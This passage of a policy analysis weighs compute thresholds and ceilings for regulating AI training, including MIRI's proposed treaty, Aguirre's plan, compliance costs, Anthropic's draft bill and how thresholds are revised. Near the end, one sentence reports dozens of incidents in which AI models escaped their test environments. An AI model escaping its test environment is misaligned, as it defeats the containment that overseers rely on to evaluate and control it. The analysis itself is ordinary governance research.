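| 60× | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP ($320) | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP ($3) |

A single A100 chip at top speed would reach the lowest of these limits in about four hours.

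The yearly gain, g, matters most because its effect compounds. Learning that g is 3 and not 10 would raise a three-year limit 37-fold, while removing a tenfold uncertainty about C would raise it only tenfold. But g is poorly known. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Across that range, the simplest version of the limit would fall from 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Can anyone know the danger point?

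The value of 10²⁶ for C is an assumption, chosen because it is round and matches the American thresholds. In a post explaining the limits it favors, MIRI says nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence (an AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks), an automated AI researcher, or any other seriously dangerous system. Scaling laws don't settle this, because they predict loss, and someone would still have to work out what a given loss means in practice. They also assume that methods and data stay the same.

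C also depends on the danger. The compute needed for superintelligence may be far above 10²⁶ FLOP. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so C is below the value in the example for any harm those models can already do.

MIRI concludes from this uncertainty that the limit should be low, and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. That is sensible if the danger is real and the limit would do little harm by comparison, and people who disagree with MIRI usually dispute one of those conditions. Enforcement also restricts how low the limit can practically be. A commenter on the post thought superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and argued that a limit that low would be so hard to enforce that any plan should avoid needing one.

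If nobody can put a bound on u, the formula can't produce a safe limit. We can still start from a proposed limit and use the formula to calculate how high C would have to be for that limit to work.

### MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) give the most detailed draft of a ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and smaller runs would need no permission. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP of further training. That limit would have ruled out the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which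 took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The main limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A training run at that limit costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times as much compute. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

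MIRI describes its numbers as guesses. It imagined the treaty taking effect one or two years after it published the draft, and methods would keep improving in the meantime. If they improve 3× a year for two years, and u and p are 1, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is safe only if the danger point in 2025 was at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That minimum rises to 10²⁶ FLOP at 10× a year, and to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 60× a year, the rate in a later MIRI post. The last figure is more than any model had used at the time. MIRI calls its limit a gamble, and it is quite a large one if progress is as fast as MIRI's highest estimate.

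The treaty's drafters want to bring g down to 1 by stopping the research once the treaty is in force. They have little choice, because they want a halt that could last for decades. If g stayed at 3× a year, a limit meant to last twenty years would need a margin of about 3.5 billion. Starting from a C of 10²⁶, the limit would be about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in half a minute.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread a run across unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Training runs above 10²² could use only techniques on an approved list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar technique would have evidence of illegal research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible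 because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

This is the least certain part of the plan. If the ban worked imperfectly and methods still improved by 20% a year, the limit would need a 38-fold margin over twenty years. That is far less than 3.5 billion, but it would still use up most of the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues, who made the best-known proposal for a strict compute ceiling, say themselves that limiting only compute would let capabilities grow through better methods.

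### Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP

In Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Under his plan, governments would bar developers from using more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce any model's output and from running a model at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers would have to report any system that uses 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

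When Aguirre published the essay in February 2025, the training limit was higher than the compute used to train any existing model. By November 2026, David Sacks put the leading models at roughly that level.

The plan counts far more computing than current laws do. According to Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes*, a distilled model's total would include the computing used to train its larger teacher, and a fine-tuned model's total would include the computing used to train the original model. Operations used to prepare data and to produce an answer would also count. This should bring p much closer to 1, though to check a model's total, a regulator would have to trace every earlier model it was derived from.

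The speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second is generous. It equals the output of about 100,000 H100s at top speed. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active parameters could produce 500 million tokens a second within that limit, enough for ten million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. The limit might prevent a much larger system from running very quickly, but it would still allow an enormous automated research staff.

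If methods improve 3× a year, and u and p are 1, the training limit would hold for three years only if C were at least 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 10× a year, C would have to be at least 10³⁰ FLOP. Aguirre presents the limit as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, not as sufficient on its own, and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop less extreme but still very disruptive systems unless it is quite low. For those, the plan relies on strict liability and licensing. Aguirre also cites an estimate that the compute needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and accepts that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved at that rate. Most estimates of the rate for language models are higher. To keep the limit useful, Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower it as methods improve, or raise it if that proved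 safe.

The thousandfold gap between these two proposals equals the margin for three years of progress at 10× a year. It reflects different guesses about C and differences in how much each plan relies on its other rules.

### Would a ceiling slow the research as well?

If researchers need large training runs to discover better methods, a cap on compute would reduce g even without a ban on research. Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by asking which past discoveries a cap would have prevented. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with unusually detailed documentation. For each improvement, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments, and estimated the combined speed of the chips.

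A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips, so even the limit of 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the table would have allowed them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training to develop. Several of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to see whether they made it worse, although testing them could still take a lot of hardware.

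These caps are stricter than a ceiling on single training runs, because Barnett summed the compute of all the experiments in each paper. A ceiling would still allow any number of smaller runs. On this evidence, a ceiling near 10²⁴ FLOP would have prevented very few of the discoveries.

The study could err in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests of whether a method still helps in large runs. The list also excludes post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. Barnett did not measure how much each improvement contributed, so half of the improvements may not account for half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would presumably have used it more carefully and looked for different methods.

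The past may also be a poor guide. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap on a laboratory's total research compute might then slow progress considerably, even if a ceiling on each run did not. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a similar cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that limiting companies to 15% of their compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. This forecast is much less solid than Barnett's count of past cases, but the two are compatible because a company can run a huge number of experiments without any of them reaching a per-run ceiling.

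### When compute limits stop working

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that compute limits eventually fail if methods keep improving. The limits work only if dangerous models require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and any model trained below the limit is harmless. When better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model below the limit, governments can lower it, and they can do this repeatedly. But eventually a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. In Barnett's extreme case, one consumer graphics chip is enough to train it.

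The dates depend on g, the factor by which the danger point falls each year. The MIRI treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s at top speed perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If the danger point is 10²⁶ FLOP today, it falls to that level in a little under five years at 3× a year, in about two years and four months at 10×, and in less than sixteen months at 60×. A gaming chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. The danger point falls to that level in nine and a half years at 3×, four and a half at 10×, and two and a half at 60×.

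Regular revision therefore delays the problem without removing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the limit regularly with the help of capability tests, but still calls for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Mistakes are also hard to undo. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody trains a dangerous model, governments have to monitor far more hardware, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Nobody can say in advance when it will be too late to act. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, so that they could restrain AI later if they chose to.

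The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the conclusion depends on progress continuing at roughly its present rate. Barnett himself proposes restricting research as well, which again means not relying on compute alone.

### Is the margin too large?

The formula treats g as fixed, but a low ceiling might change it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past improvements helped large runs most. In their reconstruction, two of these improvements, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In small runs, the improvements they could account for came to less than 100× over eleven years, or at most about 1.5× a year. If g were 1.5 under a ceiling, the three-year margin would shrink from 27 to 3.4, and the limit in the simplest case would rise to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

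That is probably too optimistic for a ceiling of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, which would still allow very large runs compared with those experiments. Ho and colleagues could not check this with their benchmark data, because too few of their starting models covered a wide enough range of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have favored methods for large runs only because they expected runs to get larger. If so, a ceiling would change which methods they look for.

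Progress could also speed up. If methods improved 3× in the first year, 6× in the second and 12× in the third, the margin would be 216×. Progress can also come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a gain of about 77× at the scale of 2017's training runs, equal to about four years of steady progress at 3× a year. Scher and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 7.2×, but even that equals nearly two years of progress. A regulator who planned for the average rate would have had little warning of a jump of either size.

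Other features of the formula make the margin too wide. The 6× and 60× estimates of g come from what finished models can do, so they already include much of the benefit of post-training and reasoning. Multiplying them by a p of 10 counts some of that benefit twice, so the $3 limit in the table is lower than it needs to be. Part of p is still needed, because a user with a bigger budget than the testers may get more out of the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limits on computing in tests of AI agents changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, most tests still report a single score without showing how much computing the agent could use.

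Multiplying the worst values of every term also assumes that all the worst cases happen at once. If three independent estimates could each be wrong by a factor of ten, this method gives a margin of 1,000. But independent errors partly cancel, so under the usual statistical assumptions a margin of about 54 gives the same confidence overall as a factor of ten does for each estimate. The errors here are not fully independent, however, because a discovery that made reasoning training much more effective would raise both g and p.

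With C at 10²⁶, a defensible three-year ceiling is probably between 10²³ and a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the top of that range is below the European threshold, and the whole range would fall if C turned out to be lower. The table's lower figures require either very fast progress or some double counting.

### Why a filter needs less margin

A ceiling on compute has to keep every developer below the danger point for as long as it lasts, while a filter only has to bring the first dangerous models to a regulator's attention. Those models will usually come from the developers with the most compute, because better methods improve their models too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this benefit the performance effect. The exception is a smaller company that finds a much better method and keeps it secret.

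Suppose a regulator sets a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP and the first dangerous model takes 10²⁶. The filter catches it with a factor of ten to spare. Smaller developers could build an equally dangerous model just below the filter after about two years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, one year if it falls by a factor of 10, or seven months if it falls by a factor of 60. For a filter, H is therefore roughly the time a regulator needs to notice the first dangerous model and respond, which could be much shorter than the life of the law.

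A ceiling removes this early warning, because nobody may legally train the larger models that would provide it. The first dangerous model might instead appear just below the ceiling, built with methods that nobody has tried at a larger scale. The MIRI treaty tries to address this with a filter below its ceiling. Officials would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and evaluate the resulting models. They could lower both thresholds if those models became more capable despite the research ban.

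## What would a low limit cost in low-risk work?

A limit meant to last three years would probably have to be between 10²³ and a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have already trained many useful models with more compute than that, and most pose no obvious catastrophic risk. How much a low limit would hinder low-risk work depends on how many such models it covers and what the law requires of their developers.

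### What lies between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP

The table lists seven systems released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the estimates come from applying the usual rule of thumb to the sizes that developers published. The GraphCast figure assumes that its chips ran at top speed for all four weeks of training, so the true figure is lower.

| System | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest round limit that allows it |
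|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Forecasts the weather | Up to 2 × 10²² | 10²³ |
| TinyLlama | Small general language model | 2 × 10²² | 10²³ |
| phi-4 (Microsoft) | Small language model, good at mathematics | 8 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Meditron-70B | Answers medical questions | 9 × 10²³, nearly all of it from its base model, Llama 2 | 10²⁴ |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | Designs proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
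| Evo 2 (Arc Institute and others) | Analyzes and writes DNA sequences | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Large general language model | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

GraphCast is the clearest case of low-risk work, because it only forecasts the weather. TinyLlama is too weak to help anyone do much harm. Meditron could hurt a patient with bad advice, but frontier AI laws target mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and medical regulators already deal with harm to individual patients. Phi-4 was also plausibly low-risk by the standards of 2024.

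The two biology models are harder to classify. A model that helps chemists design a useful protein might help someone else design a harmful one. For that reason, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. President Biden's executive order would have required reports on models like these at 10²³ FLOP. A general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would treat ESM3 the same as a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute, although their dangers are quite different.

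Lawmakers can avoid some false alarms by defining which models a rule covers. California's law covers only foundation models, and the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose ones, so a weather model would probably fall outside both, however much compute it used. A ceiling on all training runs would need an explicit exception to exclude it.

These examples are also weak evidence about future models. If training methods become 3× more efficient each year, a developer who used phi-4's compute two years later could train a model that would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. At 10× a year, the model would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B took. A limit at phi-4's compute would forbid more valuable work than the table suggests, and some of that work would be less clearly safe.

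Lowering the limit also extends it to developers with smaller budgets. According to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. By mid-2025, more than 30 models were above 10²⁵ and between 50 and 100 were above 10²⁴. At the chip prices quoted earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000, which many startups can afford. A run of 10²³ costs about $70,000, and one of 10²² costs about $7,000, which a university group or a determined hobbyist could afford.

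### Paperwork under a filter

The Center for Data Innovation calls the burden on developers of harmless models a "compliance tax". There are few estimates of its size, and the best-known figures measure other things.

The most relevant official estimate is from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that drafted reporting rules under President Biden's order. In 2024, it estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and it expected the rules to cover at most about fifteen companies. That is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $150 an hour, the reports would cost each company about $50,000 a year. Testing and security would cost extra, because the estimate covers only the reports.

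In 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. This often-quoted estimate covers products such as software for screening job applicants, regardless of how much compute went into them. Neither figure can be used to estimate the costs for a company with a frontier model.

Anthropic (2026) proposes much heavier duties in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Developers would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. They would also issue a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, run a security program with regular penetration tests (staged attacks on their own systems), and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. These duties would clearly take more than two months of one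 person's time.

Most of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 50% for a startup with $10 million.

However, a large developer that has already complied for its best model could release a weaker, harmless one with fairly little extra work. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would have to publish a new system card (a public document on a model's abilities and risks) only if the new model were materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the listed risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

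A developer slightly above a threshold can also get below it with little effect on the model's performance. Under the scaling law used earlier, cutting a run's compute by 10% raises its loss by about 0.5%. This limits the burden on developers near the threshold, but a regulator may see a cluster of models just below it.

### Lost and delayed products under a ceiling

Developers can also stay under a ceiling by trimming compute if their model is only slightly too large. ESM3 exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by about 7%, and its developers could presumably have trained a nearly identical model within that limit. Evo 2's developers would have had to halve its compute, which is a bigger sacrifice. Under a limit of 10²², each model would have had around a hundredth of its compute or less, and might not have been worth building.

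If methods keep improving, a ceiling delays most products instead of preventing them. If a useful model today needs ten times the compute the ceiling allows, developers could build it legally after about two years of progress at 3× a year, and sooner at the higher rates. But a dangerous model that needs the same compute would become legal to train at the same time, so faster progress shortens the delay for useful products and also makes a fixed ceiling less safe.

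A plan that also stops research, as the MIRI treaty would, keeps dangerous models out of reach for longer, but it makes the delay close to a permanent loss. People should therefore not claim both the small loss of a temporary delay and the safety of a research ban for the same plan. The treaty would harm specialized work less, because research on particular applications would stay legal.

Estimates of what a ceiling would cost in lost products are mostly guesswork, and they are probably too low. The most valuable products may be ones that nobody has thought of, and a developer who never trains a model can't show what it would have done.

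### Large firms and work abroad

A filter with high fixed costs helps established companies, but the effect of a ceiling on competition is less clear. A ceiling would hold a company that can afford a $700 million training run to the same 10²⁴ FLOP as one that can afford only $700,000. Companies would then compete on methods, data, and the computing they use to run their models. Large companies would still have advantages in these areas, but the advantages may be smaller.

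Whether work moves abroad depends on what the law regulates. The EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, wherever the models were trained, so a developer can't avoid them by training abroad, only by giving up European customers. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mainly over data protection, so it is weak evidence about compute thresholds.

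A company can escape a national ceiling on training by training its model in another country. The country with the ceiling would then lose the work and still face much of the risk. This is a strong reason to make a ceiling international. It is a much weaker objection to reporting duties, which are rarely burdensome enough to justify moving a laboratory.

### Would Anthropic's bill reach startups?

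On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks attacked it the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. Sacks made more remarks on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, according to EconoTimes.

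Sacks objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ he attributes to the leading models. His objection would be strong if the rules applied to everyone above 10²⁵. A run of that size costs about $7 million, and a startup could raise that much and still have no one to spare for risk reports.

But Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also says that the rules should apply only where both the compute and financial conditions are met. A startup that trains a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model on a budget of $50 million would therefore have no duties under these rules.

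The disagreement therefore depends on whether the bill keeps the second condition. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The Chinese business site Huxiu also takes the draft's scope from the framework, and its article *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) counts only five companies that would qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That list looks short, since Microsoft and Amazon also spend heavily on AI and train large models, but even ten companies would be far from most of Silicon Valley.

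24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute threshold and says the bill classifies models above it as frontier systems. That could be true without supporting Sacks's conclusion, because California's law also defines a frontier model by compute alone but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks is right about startups if Anthropic's draft departs from its framework and puts the full duties on every developer above 10²⁵, but he is mostly wrong about them if the draft follows the framework.

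His claim still has some support because he said "eventually." Computing gets cheaper, so a 10²⁵ run might cost $700,000 in seven years, and almost any large software company could then meet the first condition. The revenue threshold rises only with inflation, while sales of AI products are growing fast. The framework would also have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Revised criteria or a capability threshold could bring in smaller developers.

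The law would cover a few startups from the beginning, because some new AI companies spend more than $1 billion a year on research before they sell much. These companies could afford an evaluator. The law might still affect a more ordinary startup indirectly, if it builds its product on a covered model and the supplier raises prices or has to withdraw the model.

The Great American AI Act, a rival proposal in the House, combines the conditions differently. Its compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes two tiers of developer, with gross revenue above $50 million and above $500 million. A company with $60 million in revenue and a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would fall into the lower tier, but Anthropic's framework would exempt it unless it spent over $1 billion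 on research. The House proposal would exempt a company with $600 million in AI revenue and a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, but Anthropic's framework would cover it. The proposal with the higher compute threshold is therefore not more lenient for every small developer.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ to match the leading models would spare more developers, but it would also miss many models. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶. If the concern is startups, a test of company size would protect them more directly than a higher compute threshold and would miss fewer models from large laboratories.

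### Do thresholds protect small developers?

Sacks treats the threshold as the source of the burden on small firms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the autumn of 2024 after Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that thresholds exempt most developers from regulation. Without a threshold, a government looking for dangerous models would have to require tests of every new model, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

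Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a serious set of tests costs $200,000 per model. Testing all of them would cost $200 million. If a compute threshold selected 30, testing would cost $6 million, and the other 970 would need no tests. The threshold would save $194 million, and its selection could be rough as long as few of the 970 were dangerous.

Transformer also rejects several other ways to select models. The number of users, for example, is known only after release, which may be too late. The article favored compute because the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most of it. That was a fair description of 2024, but it fits less well now that reasoning training adds so much ability with so few operations. Transformer anticipated this problem and suggested counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, or also covering models that perform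 as well as those above the threshold. The second suggestion would require some of the testing that the threshold was meant to avoid.

The argument against testing everything is convincing. It does not show that the threshold has to be based on compute, since any cheap first test would spare most developers. It also depends on the threshold being fairly high. Transformer expected one that rises slowly and applies to only a handful of companies. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would exempt almost no one who trains a serious language model. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin but protects fewer small developers, so a law based on compute alone can't offer much of both.

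### If existing models stay in use

A training ceiling may cost less than it seems if people can keep using existing models. Most businesses have not yet made full use of those models and could keep finding new applications for years. Suppose that existing models are worth $100 billion a year, that wider use alone would raise this to $150 billion, and that new models would raise it further to $200 billion. A ceiling on new training would then cost $50 billion a year, while a ban on all large models would cost $200 billion.

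The MIRI treaty would allow this kind of improvement, up to a limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. Meditron's developers trained Llama 2 on about 48 billion tokens of medical text, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or just over a fifth of that allowance. Many other specialized models also start from a general model that someone else has trained, so developers could still build them under a ceiling on new training.

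This is a good reply to the claim that a ceiling would lose the benefits of AI, but it has limits. It doesn't help with models such as Evo 2, which needed a large training run on a new kind of data. The gap between old and possible new models also widens each year, so the reply is much stronger for a three-year pause than for a twenty-year one. And if the ceiling is below the compute of existing models, keeping those models in use protects the companies that own them, because newcomers could never legally match them unless those companies publish or license their models.

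The safety case for a low limit is also weaker because a ceiling on new training doesn't restrict models already in use, even if one turns out to be dangerous.

### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

Let M be the harm from failing to cover a dangerous model and F the cost of covering a harmless one. In the earlier example with thirty models, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP removed one miss and added 24 false alarms. The lower threshold is worth having if:

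M > 24 × F

Under a filter, F might be $2 million for tests and reports. The lower threshold then pays for itself if covering the dangerous model prevents more than $48 million in expected harm. A 5% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster would be enough, since that is $50 million in expected harm. Under a ceiling, F is the value of a lost or delayed model. If that is $500 million, covering the dangerous model would have to prevent more than $12 billion in expected harm. Someone can therefore support a filter at 10²⁵ and oppose a ceiling there while holding the same view of the danger.

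The number 24 comes from an invented example, and the real figure is unknown. If one in a thousand of the additional models is dangerous, the number rises to 999. Each further cut in the threshold will usually bring in more models, with a smaller share of them dangerous, so the case for going lower weakens even if the first cut was worthwhile. Better methods counteract this over time because they make smaller models more dangerous.

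People who think a single miss could end in human extinction set M so high that almost no number of false alarms outweighs it. This is essentially MIRI's position. Critics can reply that the chance of such a miss is tiny, or that losing products also harms people, since patients can die when a medicine is delayed. The second point is sound but limited, because society can usually recover from a delay.

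The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill was partly about the same weights. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In effect, the draft requires the court to weigh F but lets the judge decide whether to weigh M.

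Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model can be abused, though he agreed that the standard can't be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz answers that some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. That seems the better order for a model already in use if a court reviews the decision quickly, because a wrongly blocked model can return within days. Mistakes caused by a training ceiling can't be corrected this way.

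## Can regular revision replace a large safety margin?

Much of the safety margin exists because a limit has to last. If methods improve 3× a year, a limit that stands for three years needs a margin of 27 for better methods. A limit that officials revise every six months needs far less:

3⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.7

If progress is 10× a year, a safety margin that covers six months of progress is about 3×, compared with 1,000× for one that covers three years. At 60× a year, the margins are about 8× and 216,000×. If the danger point is 10²⁶ FLOP and progress is 3× a year, the first limit could be 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the six-month margin, instead of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the three-year margin.

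Officials have to lower the looser limit by a factor of 1.7 at every revision. In the final six months of the three years, it reaches 3.7 × 10²⁴, the same as the fixed limit. Until then, developers can train larger models than the fixed limit would allow.

Regular revision also doesn't reduce the other parts of the margin. If the danger point is uncertain by a factor of ten and uncounted computing adds another factor of ten, the total margin is still a factor of about 170. A sudden advance could also come between two revisions. Even the lower estimate of the Transformer's gain, 7.2×, is four times what a six-month margin allows for.

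The calculation assumes that each revision takes effect at once. In practice, the limit has to last for the time between revisions plus the time it takes to turn new evidence into a new limit. If officials change the limit every six months but each change takes a year to prepare, the limit has to cover eighteen months of progress, which requires a margin of about 5.

### Who can change the number?

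The European Commission has the stronger of the two existing powers. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it amend the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member governments) objects. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change. A determined Commission could probably finish the process within a year.

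Revision has not yet changed the EU AI Act's threshold, which was still 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026, 26 months after the Act came into force. If methods had improved 3× a year, a training run of that size would by then have matched one of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the original methods. But the Commission has had little experience on which to base a change. It gained the power to demand access to frontier models only in August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

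California's review is weaker because only the Legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update them. It also directs the department to align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's public register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filed report, and the threshold is still 10²⁶.

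Even with an annual review, the margin has to cover more than one year of progress. The California Department of Technology stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, so suppose it relies on evidence from mid-2026 and the Legislature passes a new number in 2027. California laws normally take effect the following January, so the number would apply from January 2028 until at least January 2029. It would have to cover about two years and seven months of progress, which requires a margin of 17× if progress is 3× a year and nearly 400× if it is 10× a year.

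The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have allowed quicker changes by having the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer every year by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If the Attorney General found that developers well behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk, however, the office could propose a plan to the Legislature but could not cover those developers itself. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), reports that legislators removed the power to update the definition as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

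Other American attempts to let an agency set the threshold also failed. The revoked executive order had told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, and the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

Experts have called for thresholds that can be updated. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a compute threshold should come with a mechanism for changing it. A draft of the expert report behind SB 53, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, called for thresholds to be "readily updated to avoid ossification."

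Giving an agency this power carries legal risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies can change rules faster than legislatures and often know more about the subject, but companies have more grounds to challenge a regulation in court than a statute. American federal courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The paper suggests combining a general definition in the statute with a more detailed one that an agency can update. A challenge would be harder to win if the statute clearly gave the agency authority over the threshold.

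Governments can act faster when they are alarmed. After dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, the Governor of California proposed binding standards and shutdown powers six weeks before the first SB 53 review was due. But the Legislature would still have to act on most of these proposals, and a safety margin shouldn't depend on an alarming incident happening in time.

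### Should the number go down or up?

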